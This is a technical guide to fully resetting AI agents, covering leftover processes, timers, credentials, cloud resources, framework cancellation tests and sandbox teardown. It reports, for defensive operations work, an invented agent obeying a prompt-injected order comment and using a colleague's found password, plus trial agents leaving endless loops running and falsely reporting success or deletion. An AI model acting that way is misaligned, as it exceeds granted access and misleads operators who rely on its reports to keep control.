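# Revoking credentials and removing processes and cloud resources when an AI agent is reset

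## What outlives an agent's context, and what a complete reset must remove

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines AI agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is anything the model can call on, such as a command line, a browser or a company database. The model receives a task and a description of its tools, then writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, defines agents as identified and authorised software. Outside systems identify an agent and grant it permissions, so closing a chat window is not enough to stop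 it.

An agent's *context* is the text that its model works from in the current session. It holds the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and the results the tools have returned. The *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent, may want to clear the context because it has grown long. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately a model recalls information as its context grows. A mistake made early in a session also stays in the text, where later steps build on it, and over many hours the work can drift from the operator's goal. The most serious reason to clear the context is prompt injection. A web page or email that the agent reads may contain text worded as a command, and the model has no dependable way to tell it from the operator's own commands. Starting with a fresh context removes all of this from the model's view.

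A *reset* means ending an agent's current run and starting again from a chosen clean state. Clearing the context is only part of a reset, because the agent's actions have already changed other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, write that a single task can leave behind remote subtasks, queue entries, scheduled jobs, delegated credentials and reservations. They call these *carriers*, defined as "any durable or live object that can preserve, transmit, or exercise authority". In other words, a carrier is anything that can act, or let something act, after the session that made it has ended. An agent's *footprint* is all its carriers plus every other lasting change it has made. The *inventory* is the operator's record of the footprint, and it may be incomplete.

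In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `/clear` command empties the conversation but leaves background tasks running, so it is not a complete reset. The command used to kill those tasks too, but Anthropic's *Changelog* lists that as a bug fixed in version 2.1.72, and the command now clears only foreground tasks. This suits a programmer who wants a new conversation while a test server stays up. But if an operator clears the context because something has gone wrong, the agent's background work continues.

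### An invented agent and its leftovers

Suppose a small company sells concert tickets online, and its only engineer asks an agent to build an internal page showing each day's sales. The agent runs on the engineer's laptop and has a token (a string of characters that works like a password) for the company's account with a payment firm.

The agent writes the page and starts a development server, a program that displays the unfinished page in a browser. It schedules a job to refresh the figures at two o'clock each night. The job needs its own access to the payment data, so the agent uses the token to create an API key, a long-lasting credential for programs, and saves the key in a file. Two years of old orders are too much for the laptop, so the agent starts a rented cloud server, splits the orders into 400 batches and puts them in a queue, from which the server takes one batch at a time. The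 agent uses a database password it found in a colleague's settings file to read the orders. It then registers a webhook, an address that the payment firm's computers will call whenever a customer pays. Throughout the work, it keeps progress notes in a file.

Then the agent reads an order with a customer comment written as an instruction to send sales summaries to an outside address. It sends one email and copies the instruction into its notes. The engineer notices and clears the context.

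The next instance of the agent starts with an empty conversation, but almost everything else is unchanged because it doesn't depend on the model's context. The development server is still running on the laptop, and the nightly job will run at two. The API key, the token and the colleague's password still work. The cloud server is still charging by the hour and has 310 batches left to process. The payment firm will call the webhook address at the next sale.

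### Two ways a remnant defeats a reset

A remnant such as the nightly job or the cloud server can keep acting when no model is running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes real cases from a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model memory, scheduling and messaging. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write a timestamp into a file and monitor the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, both endless loops, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned of problems including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. In another attempt, a second agent, Flux, created a scheduled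 job that would check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The researchers designed these requests to provoke loops, and in the first of their four attempts Ash checked some files for about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. The trial therefore doesn't show how often agents leave things running. It does show that an ordinary-sounding request for monitoring can end in a permanent process, and that the agent may report the job as finished. Shapira and colleagues also mention that scheduled tasks in their setup often failed to fire because of software bugs, so a timer that has been silent for a day may still exist.

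The other route is through the next instance of the agent, which can get state or access from a remnant. Agents keep notes so that they can continue their work after their context is cleared. Anthropic describes a version of its Claude model that plays a Pokémon game, reads its own notes after each context reset and continues training sequences that last for hours. In the same way, the new instance of the ticket company's agent would get the customer's instruction back as soon as it opened the notes file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from stored experience, points out that stored material can start out harmless and become unsafe, for example when a memory file or workflow rule applies a remark from one conversation to every later one.

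The new instance may also search the project folder, find the saved API key and use it, although nobody gave that instance access.

OpenClaw's periodic check-ins combine both routes. By default, the framework wakes the agent every thirty minutes and prompts it to follow a checklist file. The agent can edit this file and its own operating instructions. A line the agent added to the checklist before a reset would reach the model again within half an hour, with no human involved.

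Cleaning the files without clearing the context also fails. A researcher in the same trial pressed Ash to delete the names of lab members from its memory. Ash removed them from the files and said the record was gone, but the current session's context still contained the whole conversation, and in a separate private chat Ash acknowledged knowing the researcher. Saved sessions also keep old context, and a colleague who reopens the wrong one can undo the clean-up. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code preserves the old conversation after `/clear` so that the user can resume it. Resuming a session from the command line also restores unexpired timers set with the product's scheduling tool, according to Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks.

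### A checklist by kind of carrier

An operator needs to know who can see each carrier and who can end it, and these are often different people. The table sorts the ticket company's leftovers by who can see them and who can end them.

| Kind of carrier | In the example | Who can see it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local processes | Development server | Usually anyone with an account on the machine, in its list of running programs | The account that started the process, or the machine's administrator |
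| Timers | Nightly job | The account that owns the schedule, and the administrator; for a timer on a vendor's servers, users of the vendor account | The same people |
| Credentials issued to the agent | Payment token | The engineer and the payment firm | The payment firm, usually at the engineer's request |
| Credentials the agent found or created | Colleague's database password; new API key | The firm's list of keys includes the new key; only file and database logs could reveal use of the password | The database administrator, who must then give the colleague a new password; the payment firm for the key |
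| Cloud resources | Rented server and its disk | Anyone with read access to the cloud account who looks in the right region | Anyone with permission to delete there |
| Queued work | 310 waiting batches | The queue's administrator; once a worker has taken a batch, whoever runs the worker | The same people |
| State held by outsiders | Webhook registration; the email | The payment firm and the engineer; the email's recipient | The engineer can withdraw the webhook; only the recipient can delete the received email |

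The notes file is not in the table because it cannot act. It is still part of the footprint, and anyone who can edit the project folder can remove it.

Claude Code stops its local background tasks when the program exits. Anthropic states that on macOS and Linux this includes processes that have detached themselves from the shell that started them. If the user moves the session to the background instead of exiting, its tasks keep running. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line agents and found that a reported stop can leave the underlying process alive.

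Timers differ widely in how long they last. A recurring task inside a Claude Code session runs only while the program is open and expires after seven days, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Anthropic also offers cloud schedules that run independently of any session. The ticket company's agent created an entry in a computer's ordinary job scheduler, and such entries normally don't expire.

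It matters whether an agent was given a credential or found or created it, because the engineer has a record only of those it was given. The API key appears in the payment firm's list, but the agent was working through the company's account, and South warns that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. The list may therefore name the engineer as the key's creator. The colleague's password is even harder to trace, because using an existing password adds nothing to any list of credentials.

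Operators most easily misjudge queued work and outside state because they tend to rely on more local signals. Zhu and Wang describe what the usual signals leave uncertain. When a process exits, the operator knows only that this process has ended, not what happened to work that had already moved to a queue or another company. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service accepted the request or tried to act on it, but messages already sent may still take effect. Revoking a token does not affect credentials derived from it or jobs that a service accepted earlier. The ticket company's engineer could get all three signals and still have a cloud server processing batches overnight.

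All of this assumes that someone knows the agent exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow agent" for an automation that can call tools but that the organisation has never registered. Downstream systems may receive only a generic key that nothing links to an agent or an owner. The paper recommends that inventories record not just credentials but also which tools each agent can call, what data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create, and who answers for it. It adds that heavy paperwork drives people to create agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than not registering it.

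### Revocation, deprovisioning and completeness

*Revocation* makes a credential invalid before it expires. *Deprovisioning* removes an identity along with all its permissions, registrations and credentials. If the engineer revokes the payment token, only that token stops working. Any account the agent has of its own remains, and anyone holding another credential for that account can still access it.

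For this reason, South argues that revoking current credentials is not enough when an operator retires an agent or suspects that someone has compromised its identity. The white paper recommends sending a formal removal signal to every connected system. Its example uses SCIM, a protocol companies use to create and delete staff accounts across many services, with a draft extension that would give agents their own type of record. Deleting that record would remove the agent's entitlements on every service that receives the signal and acts on it. It would not remove the ticket company's API key, which belongs to the company's account rather than to any identity of the agent's.

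Surapani and colleagues would keep more, and propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that withdrawing authority does not also delete the records that investigators need. The two positions are compatible if deprovisioning removes all of the agent's ability to act but keeps its history. When the same agent will go back to work after a routine reset, revoking its credentials and issuing new ones is usually proportionate. How easy this is depends on the type of credential. Surapani and colleagues rate revoking fixed API keys as "manual, irregular", while the identities that cloud platforms issue to running programs are short-lived and simple to replace.

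A token can also stay valid after the consent behind it has ended, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state. The survey found almost no research on retiring a token when its authority lapses, or on recording which credential permitted which action.

Neither revocation nor deprovisioning stops the development server or deletes the rented machine. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes broader rules for ending an agent, under which the system cancels tool calls in progress, revokes tokens, closes sessions and writes a final audit record. If a call cannot be cancelled, the system records a compensating action or a limited repair plan. The paper does not test this design, but the design addresses irreversible effects, which a simple "stop" command does not.

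A reset is *complete* when every item in the footprint has ended, expired, been taken over by a named person, or been listed by the operator as beyond reach. The ticket company would need all of these except expiry. The engineer stops the development server, empties the queue, deletes the cloud server, withdraws the webhook, and revokes the token and the key. The engineer also deletes the notes file, or at least the customer's line in it. The finance manager wants the nightly figures, so the job stays under the manager's name, with a new credential that can only read sales data. Handing over is often better than deleting, because other people may depend on something an agent built. The email has left the company's control, so the engineer records what it contained and who received it.

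The engineer should stop the old run first, because it may create new items while the engineer is counting. Before clearing anything, the engineer should also save the session's transcript, which is the handiest starting point for listing what the agent did. The engineer then needs to check each entry against the machine, the cloud account or the payment firm's own records, because Shapira and colleagues saw several cases in which an agent reported success but the state of the system contradicted the report.

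The definition covers the agent's whole footprint, but an operator can only check the items in the inventory. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance, in which one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving recovery means covering every place where the old influence could become active again. Zhu and Wang's protocol can prove completeness under stated assumptions, and it never counts missing evidence as success, however long the operator waits. An operator can apply the same rule without the mathematics by keeping "unknown" items separate from those "beyond reach", which have been identified but can't be removed. Any "unknown" item keeps the reset open. For example, the colleague's password stays "unknown" until someone has read the database's log and found out what else the agent did with it.

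## Stopping local processes: tests of three command-line agents and six frameworks

On Linux, the ticket company's development server will often keep running after the agent stops, though the engineer might expect it to stop too. This is because the operating system does not end a program when the program that started it ends.

Agents leave programs running in the background for good reasons. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, gave coding agents the software work behind a fruit-fly experiment, including lengthy model training. In all six Claude Code runs of the full pipeline, the agent started a long script in the background and worked on another part while it ran. In the six runs with OpenAI's Codex, the agent waited for each long script to finish. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents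 for the Terminal*, lists the ability to start persistent processes as one reason a terminal agent needs several independent safety layers.

### How a program outlives its parent

A running program is a *process*, and Linux gives each one a number. A process (the parent) starts another by copying itself, and the copy (the child) then loads the new program. The child normally receives the parent's environment variables, which are named settings that often include access tokens. So if the agent starts a shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the shell starts the development server, the server may hold the payment token.

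If the shell now exits, the kernel (the core of the operating system) leaves the server running and gives it a new parent. This is usually process 1, the first process to start when the machine boots. The server is now an *orphan process*, a running program whose original parent has exited. The new parent collects the server's exit status after the server ends, but does nothing to stop it. Killing the agent has no effect on the server either. The process list no longer links the server to the agent, because it now shows the server under process 1, where ordinary system services appear.

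Linux places related processes in a *process group* so that one signal, such as a request to terminate, can reach them all. Pressing Ctrl-C in a terminal sends an interrupt signal to the foreground group. A *session* is a larger set, usually everything started from one terminal window. When the window closes, the kernel and the shell send a hang-up signal to the session's programs, which ends most of them.

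A process can leave these sets or ignore the signals sent to them. The `nohup` command makes a program ignore the hang-up signal. The `setsid` command starts a program in a new session, so neither Ctrl-C nor closing the window stops it. Background services have used such methods for decades because a web server, for example, should keep running after its administrator logs out. An agent may use them to keep a server running between commands.

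Other programs were never the agent's descendants. Most Linux machines run a service manager, usually systemd, which starts programs on request and can restart them if they fail. When an agent registers its server as a service, it writes a description of the service and requests that the service manager start it, so the server is the service manager's child. If the description includes automatic restarts, a new copy may be running seconds after an engineer kills the server. The engineer has to stop the service and then disable it, or it may start again at the next boot.

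The ticket company's nightly job works similarly. The agent added a line to a table for cron, the standard Linux job scheduler. Cron reads its tables every minute and starts each command that is due, so cron is the job's parent process. The job has no process for most of the day, so a search of the process list at noon doesn't find it.

### Boundaries that hold every descendant

A *control group* is a set of processes that the kernel tracks and limits together. A new process begins in its parent's control group and stays there even if it changes session or becomes an orphan. To leave, a process needs permission to write to the files that define the groups, and an operator can withhold that permission. An operator who starts the agent in its own control group can later list every process still inside, whatever its name or parent.

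The operator can also freeze the group, which pauses every process in it and gives time to record what each one was doing. On Linux 5.14 and later, a single write to the group's `cgroup.kill` file ends every process in the group, including any that start during the kill, which a script that kills processes one at a time can miss.

A *process namespace* gives a set of processes its own numbering, starting at 1. Containers normally use one. An orphan inside the namespace becomes a child of the namespace's process 1, and when process 1 ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. Stopping a container therefore ends even the programs that detached themselves, which is one reason to run agents in containers. A later section covers destroying the whole machine, which goes further.

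Both boundaries cover only descendant processes. If the agent can send requests to the host's service manager, edit the host's cron tables or start other containers, the resulting processes start outside the boundary. The operator has to block those routes before the run or search each of them afterwards.

### Killing by name

Without such a boundary, people often stop programs by name. The `pkill` command signals every process whose name matches a pattern or, with the `-f` option, every process whose full command line matches. The pattern may match a colleague's program as easily as one the agent started, and it can also match the agent itself.

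In 2 of the 27 trials in which Horstmann and colleagues used Claude Code, the agent issued a `pkill` command whose pattern matched its own process, and the trial ended in the middle of the task. This can happen when an operator starts an unattended agent with its whole task written on the command line, as operators often do. If the task mentions `train.py`, a search of full command lines for `train.py` finds the agent as well as the training script.

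Two trials are too few to estimate a rate, and the pipeline used unusually many long-running scripts. But an agent told to clean up after itself during a reset could make the same mistake and end its own session halfway through. That would orphan the remaining processes and leave the operator without a report.

In four instances in the same trials, an agent also misjudged how long a training script had been running and stopped it early. The agent mistook total processor time, which adds up the work of many processor cores, for elapsed time, and claimed the script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Both errors are reasons for the operator or a fixed script, rather than the agent, to kill processes.

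It is safer to list the matches first, using `pgrep -af` with the same pattern, and then kill by process number after reading each line. An operator can also give the agent an environment variable containing a run identifier, which its descendants will normally inherit. Linux exposes each process's variables in a file under `/proc`, but Li and colleagues warn that this file shows the values from when the program was loaded, so it omits any label the program sets later. A program can also start with its variables cleared, so searching for the label is useful but can miss processes.

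### What "stop" does in three coding agents

Coding agents have their own commands for background tasks, which should make process IDs unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, one of which tested whether those commands work.

Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The researchers used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 throughout. They ran the agents in *headless* mode, without the interactive screen, and connected all three to the same model through a local relay. For the stop experiment, they replaced the model with a script that issued each product's own tool calls, so that a model's choices could not affect the product's behaviour. They judged the outcome from the state of the container, including its process table, and ignored the tool's own report, which could be wrong.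 In one run, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent program had blocked.

The three products behaved differently, each in the same way in all five of its runs:

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The stop command reported success and removed the task from the task list, but the process kept running as an orphan under process 1 |
| Codex CLI | The stop command sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session, and the task ended |
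| Gemini CLI | The product could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

Li and colleagues trace the problem to task identifiers that can refer to the wrong process. An agent usually runs a command through a shell, and the identifier can refer to that shell instead of the program inside it. Killing the shell leaves the program running as an orphan. Gemini CLI's identifiers have the same flaw, so a user who manually kills a process using an identifier from its list may also orphan the program.

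Claude Code's result is the worst of the three for a reset, because the stop command left the process running and also removed the task list entry that led to it. A person or a new instance of the agent reading the list afterwards would conclude that nothing was left. Codex CLI's method worked on the test task, but it depends on an ordinary interrupt, so a program that ignores Ctrl-C or has moved to another session would keep running.

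Li and colleagues ran each product only five times. Even five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, so they claim only that they saw no exception. But a scripted run is deterministic, so chance matters less than the choice of version and task. The researchers told the vendors about the result, and later versions may behave differently. The experiment also can't show how often users run into the problem, since a real model might check the process table after a stop and kill any surviving process itself.

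The same study reports that Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave background processes behind, while Codex CLI does some cleanup. The Claude Code result seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the program stops its background tasks, including detached ones, when it exits. The difference may come from the version, headless mode or when the researchers checked. Operators who need to be sure can check the process table after the agent exits.

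Checking the process table once may not be enough. In another experiment, Li and colleagues sampled it repeatedly and still missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. A script that runs for a fraction of a second every hour would be even easier to miss, although the loop that starts it stays in the table.

A surviving process can also expose credentials. In all three products, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, including secrets such as API keys. When Li and colleagues asked a real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, and hid it in every run under Gemini CLI. An orphan from before the reset could therefore give the next instance a token that the operator had removed from the project's files. Killing the orphan prevents this, and revoking the token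 makes any other copies useless.

As a fix, Li and colleagues propose a task identifier that covers a process and all its descendants, with a stop command that checks whether they have ended. They also propose a stop signal with a grace period, so that a program can finish or undo a half-completed step before the system kills the program. Linux already has the necessary parts: a terminate signal that lets a program clean up before it exits, a kill signal that the program cannot block, and a control group that identifies every process that should receive them.

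### Timers that survive a restart

A scheduled task needs a separate search because it may have no process when the operator looks. Li and colleagues created a lasting scheduled task in Claude Code, ended the session and then resumed the session. The task was still there, but it did not run during a 200-second wait, when it should have.

This test covered only headless mode, so it does not show that the task was harmless. The task's record still existed, and an interactive session might have run it. The resumed session did not inherit the old permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. A task created while the agent had to ask for approval could therefore come back in a session with looser rules. Li and colleagues recommend that a resumed session ask the user again about every schedule it restores. They also found that resuming loads a forged transcript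 entry without checking it, which the later section on logs discusses.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026; checked against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026) describes three schedulers in Claude Code. The `/loop` command repeats work within a session, the desktop application runs scheduled tasks, and routines run in the cloud and continue after a session ends. Soldani warns that a routine runs with every credential connected to the account and that a classifier, instead of a person, may approve its actions. The operator has to find and delete routines in the Anthropic account.

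Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks describes tools that let the model list and delete a session's timers, so the user can ask for the list in plain language. Codex CLI has no scheduling interface, according to the documentation that Li and colleagues surveyed, although OpenAI offers scheduled runs in ChatGPT. The open-source platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT can both start work on a schedule or in response to an event.

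A missing scheduling feature does not prevent an agent from scheduling work, since any agent with a shell can use the machine's own timers. These have their own commands:

| Timer | How to list it | How to cancel it | When it ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session timer | Ask the agent in that session | Ask the agent to delete it | After seven days, if it is recurring |
| Cron entry | `crontab -l` for each account; also the system-wide cron files | Delete the line | Normally never |
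| systemd timer | `systemctl list-timers --all`; add `--user` for a user's own timers | Stop and disable the timer | Normally never, if it is recurring |
| One-off `at` job | `atq` | `atrm` and the job's number | After it has run |

The engineer should delete only the agent's line from the cron table, because `crontab -r` removes every entry that the account owns, including any that people wrote. Deleting an entry does not stop a run that has already begun, so at five past two in the morning the ticket company's engineer would have to remove the cron line and then find and stop the job's process.

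Plugins can also start processes that nobody typed a command for. Soldani notes that a Claude Code plugin can start background processes, and treats removing a plugin as a procedure with several steps. Li and colleagues found no single register of such long-lived tasks in the agents they studied and no common way to stop them, so the operator has to combine the agent's own task list with the operating system's lists of processes, services and timers.

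### Cancelling a run in six frameworks

Many companies build agents from a *framework*, a software library that supplies the loop, the tools and a way to cancel a run. Cancelling a run may leave a single function call still running, rather than a whole process. If that call sends a payment after the operator has been told that the run was stopped, the payment is a *late effect*.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for late effects. Each test is the smallest program that can show the fault. It uses no language model, and a plain function stands in for the tool and an event log entry for the tool's effect. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while its tool was working. The framework failed if the log entry appeared after the caller received confirmation of the cancellation. The timeout test used a deadline instead of a cancellation. Khan fixed these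 criteria before running the tests and got the same verdicts in at least three separate environments.

| Framework and version | Cancelled during a blocking tool on a worker thread | Cancelled during a purely asynchronous tool | Deadline passes during a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
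| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stop; the framework refuses to put a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | No result | The effect lands first, and the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

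In all five Python frameworks, the effect still occurred when the tool was blocking and ran on a worker thread. This is because of how Python programs do several things at once. An *asynchronous* function pauses whenever it has to wait, for instance for a reply from a server, and a central loop runs other functions in the meantime. The loop cancels the function by raising an error inside it at a point where it is waiting, so the function stops before its next step.

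A *blocking* function, like those in many ordinary payment and database libraries, keeps control until it finishes, so it would freeze the central loop if it ran there. The framework therefore runs it in a worker thread, a second line of execution within the same process, while an asynchronous function waits for the result. When the operator cancels, the loop stops the waiting function and the caller receives confirmation. But Python has no safe general way to stop a thread from outside, so the worker thread completes its call and the payment goes through.

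JavaScript has a related problem even with asynchronous code. LangGraph.js uses the language's standard abort signal, which is only a notification, so the work continues unless the tool's own code checks for it. Whether a "cancel" button works therefore depends on the language and kind of tool behind it, which an operator can't tell from looking at the button.

Killing the whole process does end its worker threads. This is a sensible last resort on a laptop, but a company's server may run many customers' agents in one process, and killing that process would stop them all. Killing the process also cannot recall a request that has already reached another company.

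Frameworks can handle timeouts in different ways. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the effect occurred after the deadline. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it couldn't stop, so the developer learns of the problem before anything runs. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the work is done, so strictly speaking the effect isn't late, but this is little help to an operator who set the deadline to prevent the work.

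### Whether a sturdier engine solves it

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a widely used engine that records each completed step of a job so that the job can continue after a crash. Temporal's equivalent of a tool call is an *activity*, which receives a cancellation only if it sends regular progress messages, called heartbeats. A blocking activity without heartbeats produced its effect after the caller had received the cancellation, but when the same activity sent heartbeats, it detected the cancellation and produced no effect.

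An activity that ran past its deadline also took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so Khan does not count them as broken guarantees. The engine does prevent a resumed run from repeating a step it had already completed. Developers still have to make each long-running tool check for cancellation, which they can't easily do inside a third-party payment library.

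### How often late effects happen

The tests show that these frameworks permit late effects, and why. They do not measure how often these effects occur, because each program was written to produce the fault if possible. To see whether users encounter the problem, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and read the reports in full. Khan found thirteen incidents that directly showed a failure of a stop, pause or resume function, but only two concerned cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph run did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex function ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

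Khan presents the thirteen as a lower bound, because many late effects would never be reported. An operator who has seen "cancelled" may not check whether an email went out a second later, or may blame the email tool. The number of runs is also unknown, so a rate can't be calculated. The LlamaIndex report qualifies the table, which shows that framework passing the timeout test. A pass covers only the setup Khan tried and may not hold for a different tool.

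Khan excluded closed platforms, where a vendor runs the agents on its own servers, because outsiders cannot instrument them. The results therefore do not show whether a hosted platform's stop button waits for work in progress, abandons it or lets it finish unseen. A customer can test this with a harmless tool that waits a minute and then writes to a log the customer controls. The test would cover only that kind of tool and the version of the platform tested.

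### Refusing the late effect

Since the worker thread can't be stopped, Khan proposes letting it run but blocking its actions with SoundGate, a small separate program. Before an agent's tool takes an action with an outside effect, it sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a key that names the action. SoundGate returns permission or a refusal, and the tool acts only if it has permission.

Suppose the ticket company gives its agent a refund tool and routes it through SoundGate. The engineer cancels a run while a worker thread is preparing a refund, and SoundGate records the run as cancelled. The cancellation doesn't stop the thread, which then requests permission to send the refund. SoundGate checks for cancellation first and refuses the request. It also drops any actions from that run that were waiting for a person's approval. This kind of check is a *fence*, which refuses requests at the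 point of action if they were made under authority that has been withdrawn. The next instance of the agent needs a new run identifier, or the fence will refuse its requests too.

Khan repeated the cancellation tests with SoundGate in place, and it refused the late effect in all six frameworks. It also refused late effects after missed deadlines in Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI, although CrewAI's caller still had to wait past the deadline. The connecting code took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. In a separate trial on simulated retail customer service, SoundGate allowed all twenty legitimate changes the agent attempted and added about a thousandth of a second to each. The sample is small, but it suggests that the delay is not an obstacle.

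If SoundGate approves the refund just before the engineer cancels, it cannot call the refund back. By default the gate keeps its records in working memory, so an operator has to switch on a log for cancelled runs to stay cancelled after a restart. When Khan killed the gate in the middle of a run with the log on, the cancellation still held after the restart. The tools must refuse to act when they cannot reach the gate, so a gate failure also stops the agent's legitimate work.

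The guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool is left unfenced and nothing reports the omission. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for such gaps, but it can't inspect third-party libraries or follow every indirect call.

The stronger remedy is to restrict the network so that the agent's processes can reach only the gate. A tool that the developer forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error on first use, so the developer finds out. In Khan's tests with all five Python frameworks, the kernel refused the connections that bypassed the gate. Shared files and connections between programs on the same machine need further restrictions, which Khan also demonstrated. Even then, one gate covers only what one operator routes through it, and fences that span several providers need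 the protocol described near the end.

The condition matters more for coding agents than for agents with a fixed set of tools. A coding agent can write a new script and run it from the shell, and that script will not contain the 22 lines. The ticket company's nightly job is such a script. It has its own API key and calls the payment firm directly, so SoundGate would never receive a request from it. Because cron starts the job, it also runs outside any network restriction placed on the agent's processes.

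## Destroying the sandbox: hosted agent environments

If an agent runs its commands in a *sandbox* (an isolated container or virtual machine), the operator can destroy the whole sandbox at the reset instead of searching for processes and timers. This is a form of *teardown*, which also includes deleting other resources the agent created.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, memory and disk. Its processes exist only in that memory, so they all end, whatever their names or parent processes, when the host computer destroys the machine. Cron tables and service descriptions are files on the machine's disk, so they disappear when the host deletes it. Stopping a container likewise ends everything in its process namespace, and the host can then delete the container's files.

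If the ticket company had used a sandbox, teardown would have removed the development server, the nightly job, the notes file and the saved copy of the API key, whether or not the engineer knew they existed. No other single step removes as much, because most steps remove only what the inventory lists. Teardown also destroys evidence, so the engineer should first copy out the files and a list of running processes.

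Anthropic builds its hosted agents from three separate parts: a log of the session, the loop that calls the model, and the sandbox. Destroying only the sandbox leaves the log, and the conversation can survive in it, so the operator also has to start a new session.

### Time limits and what each platform keeps

The table compares sandboxes from OpenAI, the open-source Kubernetes project and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, and Google offers the project's Agent Sandbox extension on its cloud. AWS's service, AgentCore Runtime, offers either a microVM, which is a small virtual machine that AWS runs, or an Instance, which is a rented server in the customer's own account.

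| | OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes | AgentCore microVM | AgentCore Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers teardown | Deleting the session, or expiry | Manual deletion, or a shutdown time | A time limit, a stop request or a failed health check | A time limit, a stop request or deleting the session |
| Idle limit | One hour without activity or keep-alive signals | None by default | 15 minutes by default, at most 8 hours | 15 minutes by default, at most 14 days |
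| Maximum lifetime | None documented | None unless the operator sets a shutdown time | 8 hours | 8 hours by default, at most 14 days |
| What teardown wipes | Processes and the workspace | The running containers and their temporary storage | Memory and the ordinary disk | The server; its volumes too if the customer deletes the session |
| What stays by design | After expiry, output files published at the end of a turn | Separately created volumes, and snapshots | Optional session storage, and file systems the customer attached | Volumes, after a stop |

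OpenAI's one-hour limit starts only when activity and keep-alive signals have both stopped. A connected sandbox receives keep-alive signals even between turns, so an operator who stops using it can't rely on it ending within an hour. Deleting the session requests a clean-up, but the request can fail with an error while setup or a command is finishing. OpenAI advises waiting and retrying a limited number of times.

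On AgentCore, a session can continue after its machine stops. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the next call with the same session ID starts a new microVM, and the ID stays valid until the customer deletes the deployed agent. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* confirms that a session can outlast a machine's maximum lifetime by moving to a new one. A reset therefore needs a new session ID, and the operator has to remove the old one from any application that might use it. The idle limit may not stop a faulty agent's machine, because the agent's own code reports whether background work is in progress. If the agent always reports work, the machine runs until its maximum lifetime.

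When agents run on instances, several can share one server and its files, according to AWS's *Instances*, so tearing the server down for one agent interrupts the others. AWS also hides these servers from the customer's usual server lists by default, although it still bills for them, so an engineer looking for leftover servers has to change that setting first.

A Kubernetes sandbox runs until someone deletes it unless the operator has set a shutdown time. Operators can instead set a timer that starts when the sandbox finishes, but Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* warns that this timer may never start. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container every time it exits, so the sandbox never counts as finished. The project calls these "zombie sandboxes" and recommends turning off restarts for one-off jobs and setting a shutdown time for long-running sandboxes.

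When the shutdown time arrives, Kubernetes always deletes the running containers. It keeps the sandbox's entry in the cluster by default and marks it as expired, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, so a sandbox can be listed when nothing is running. Kubernetes can wake a paused sandbox when a network connection arrives. If the ticket company's webhook pointed to a paused sandbox, the next sale could wake it.

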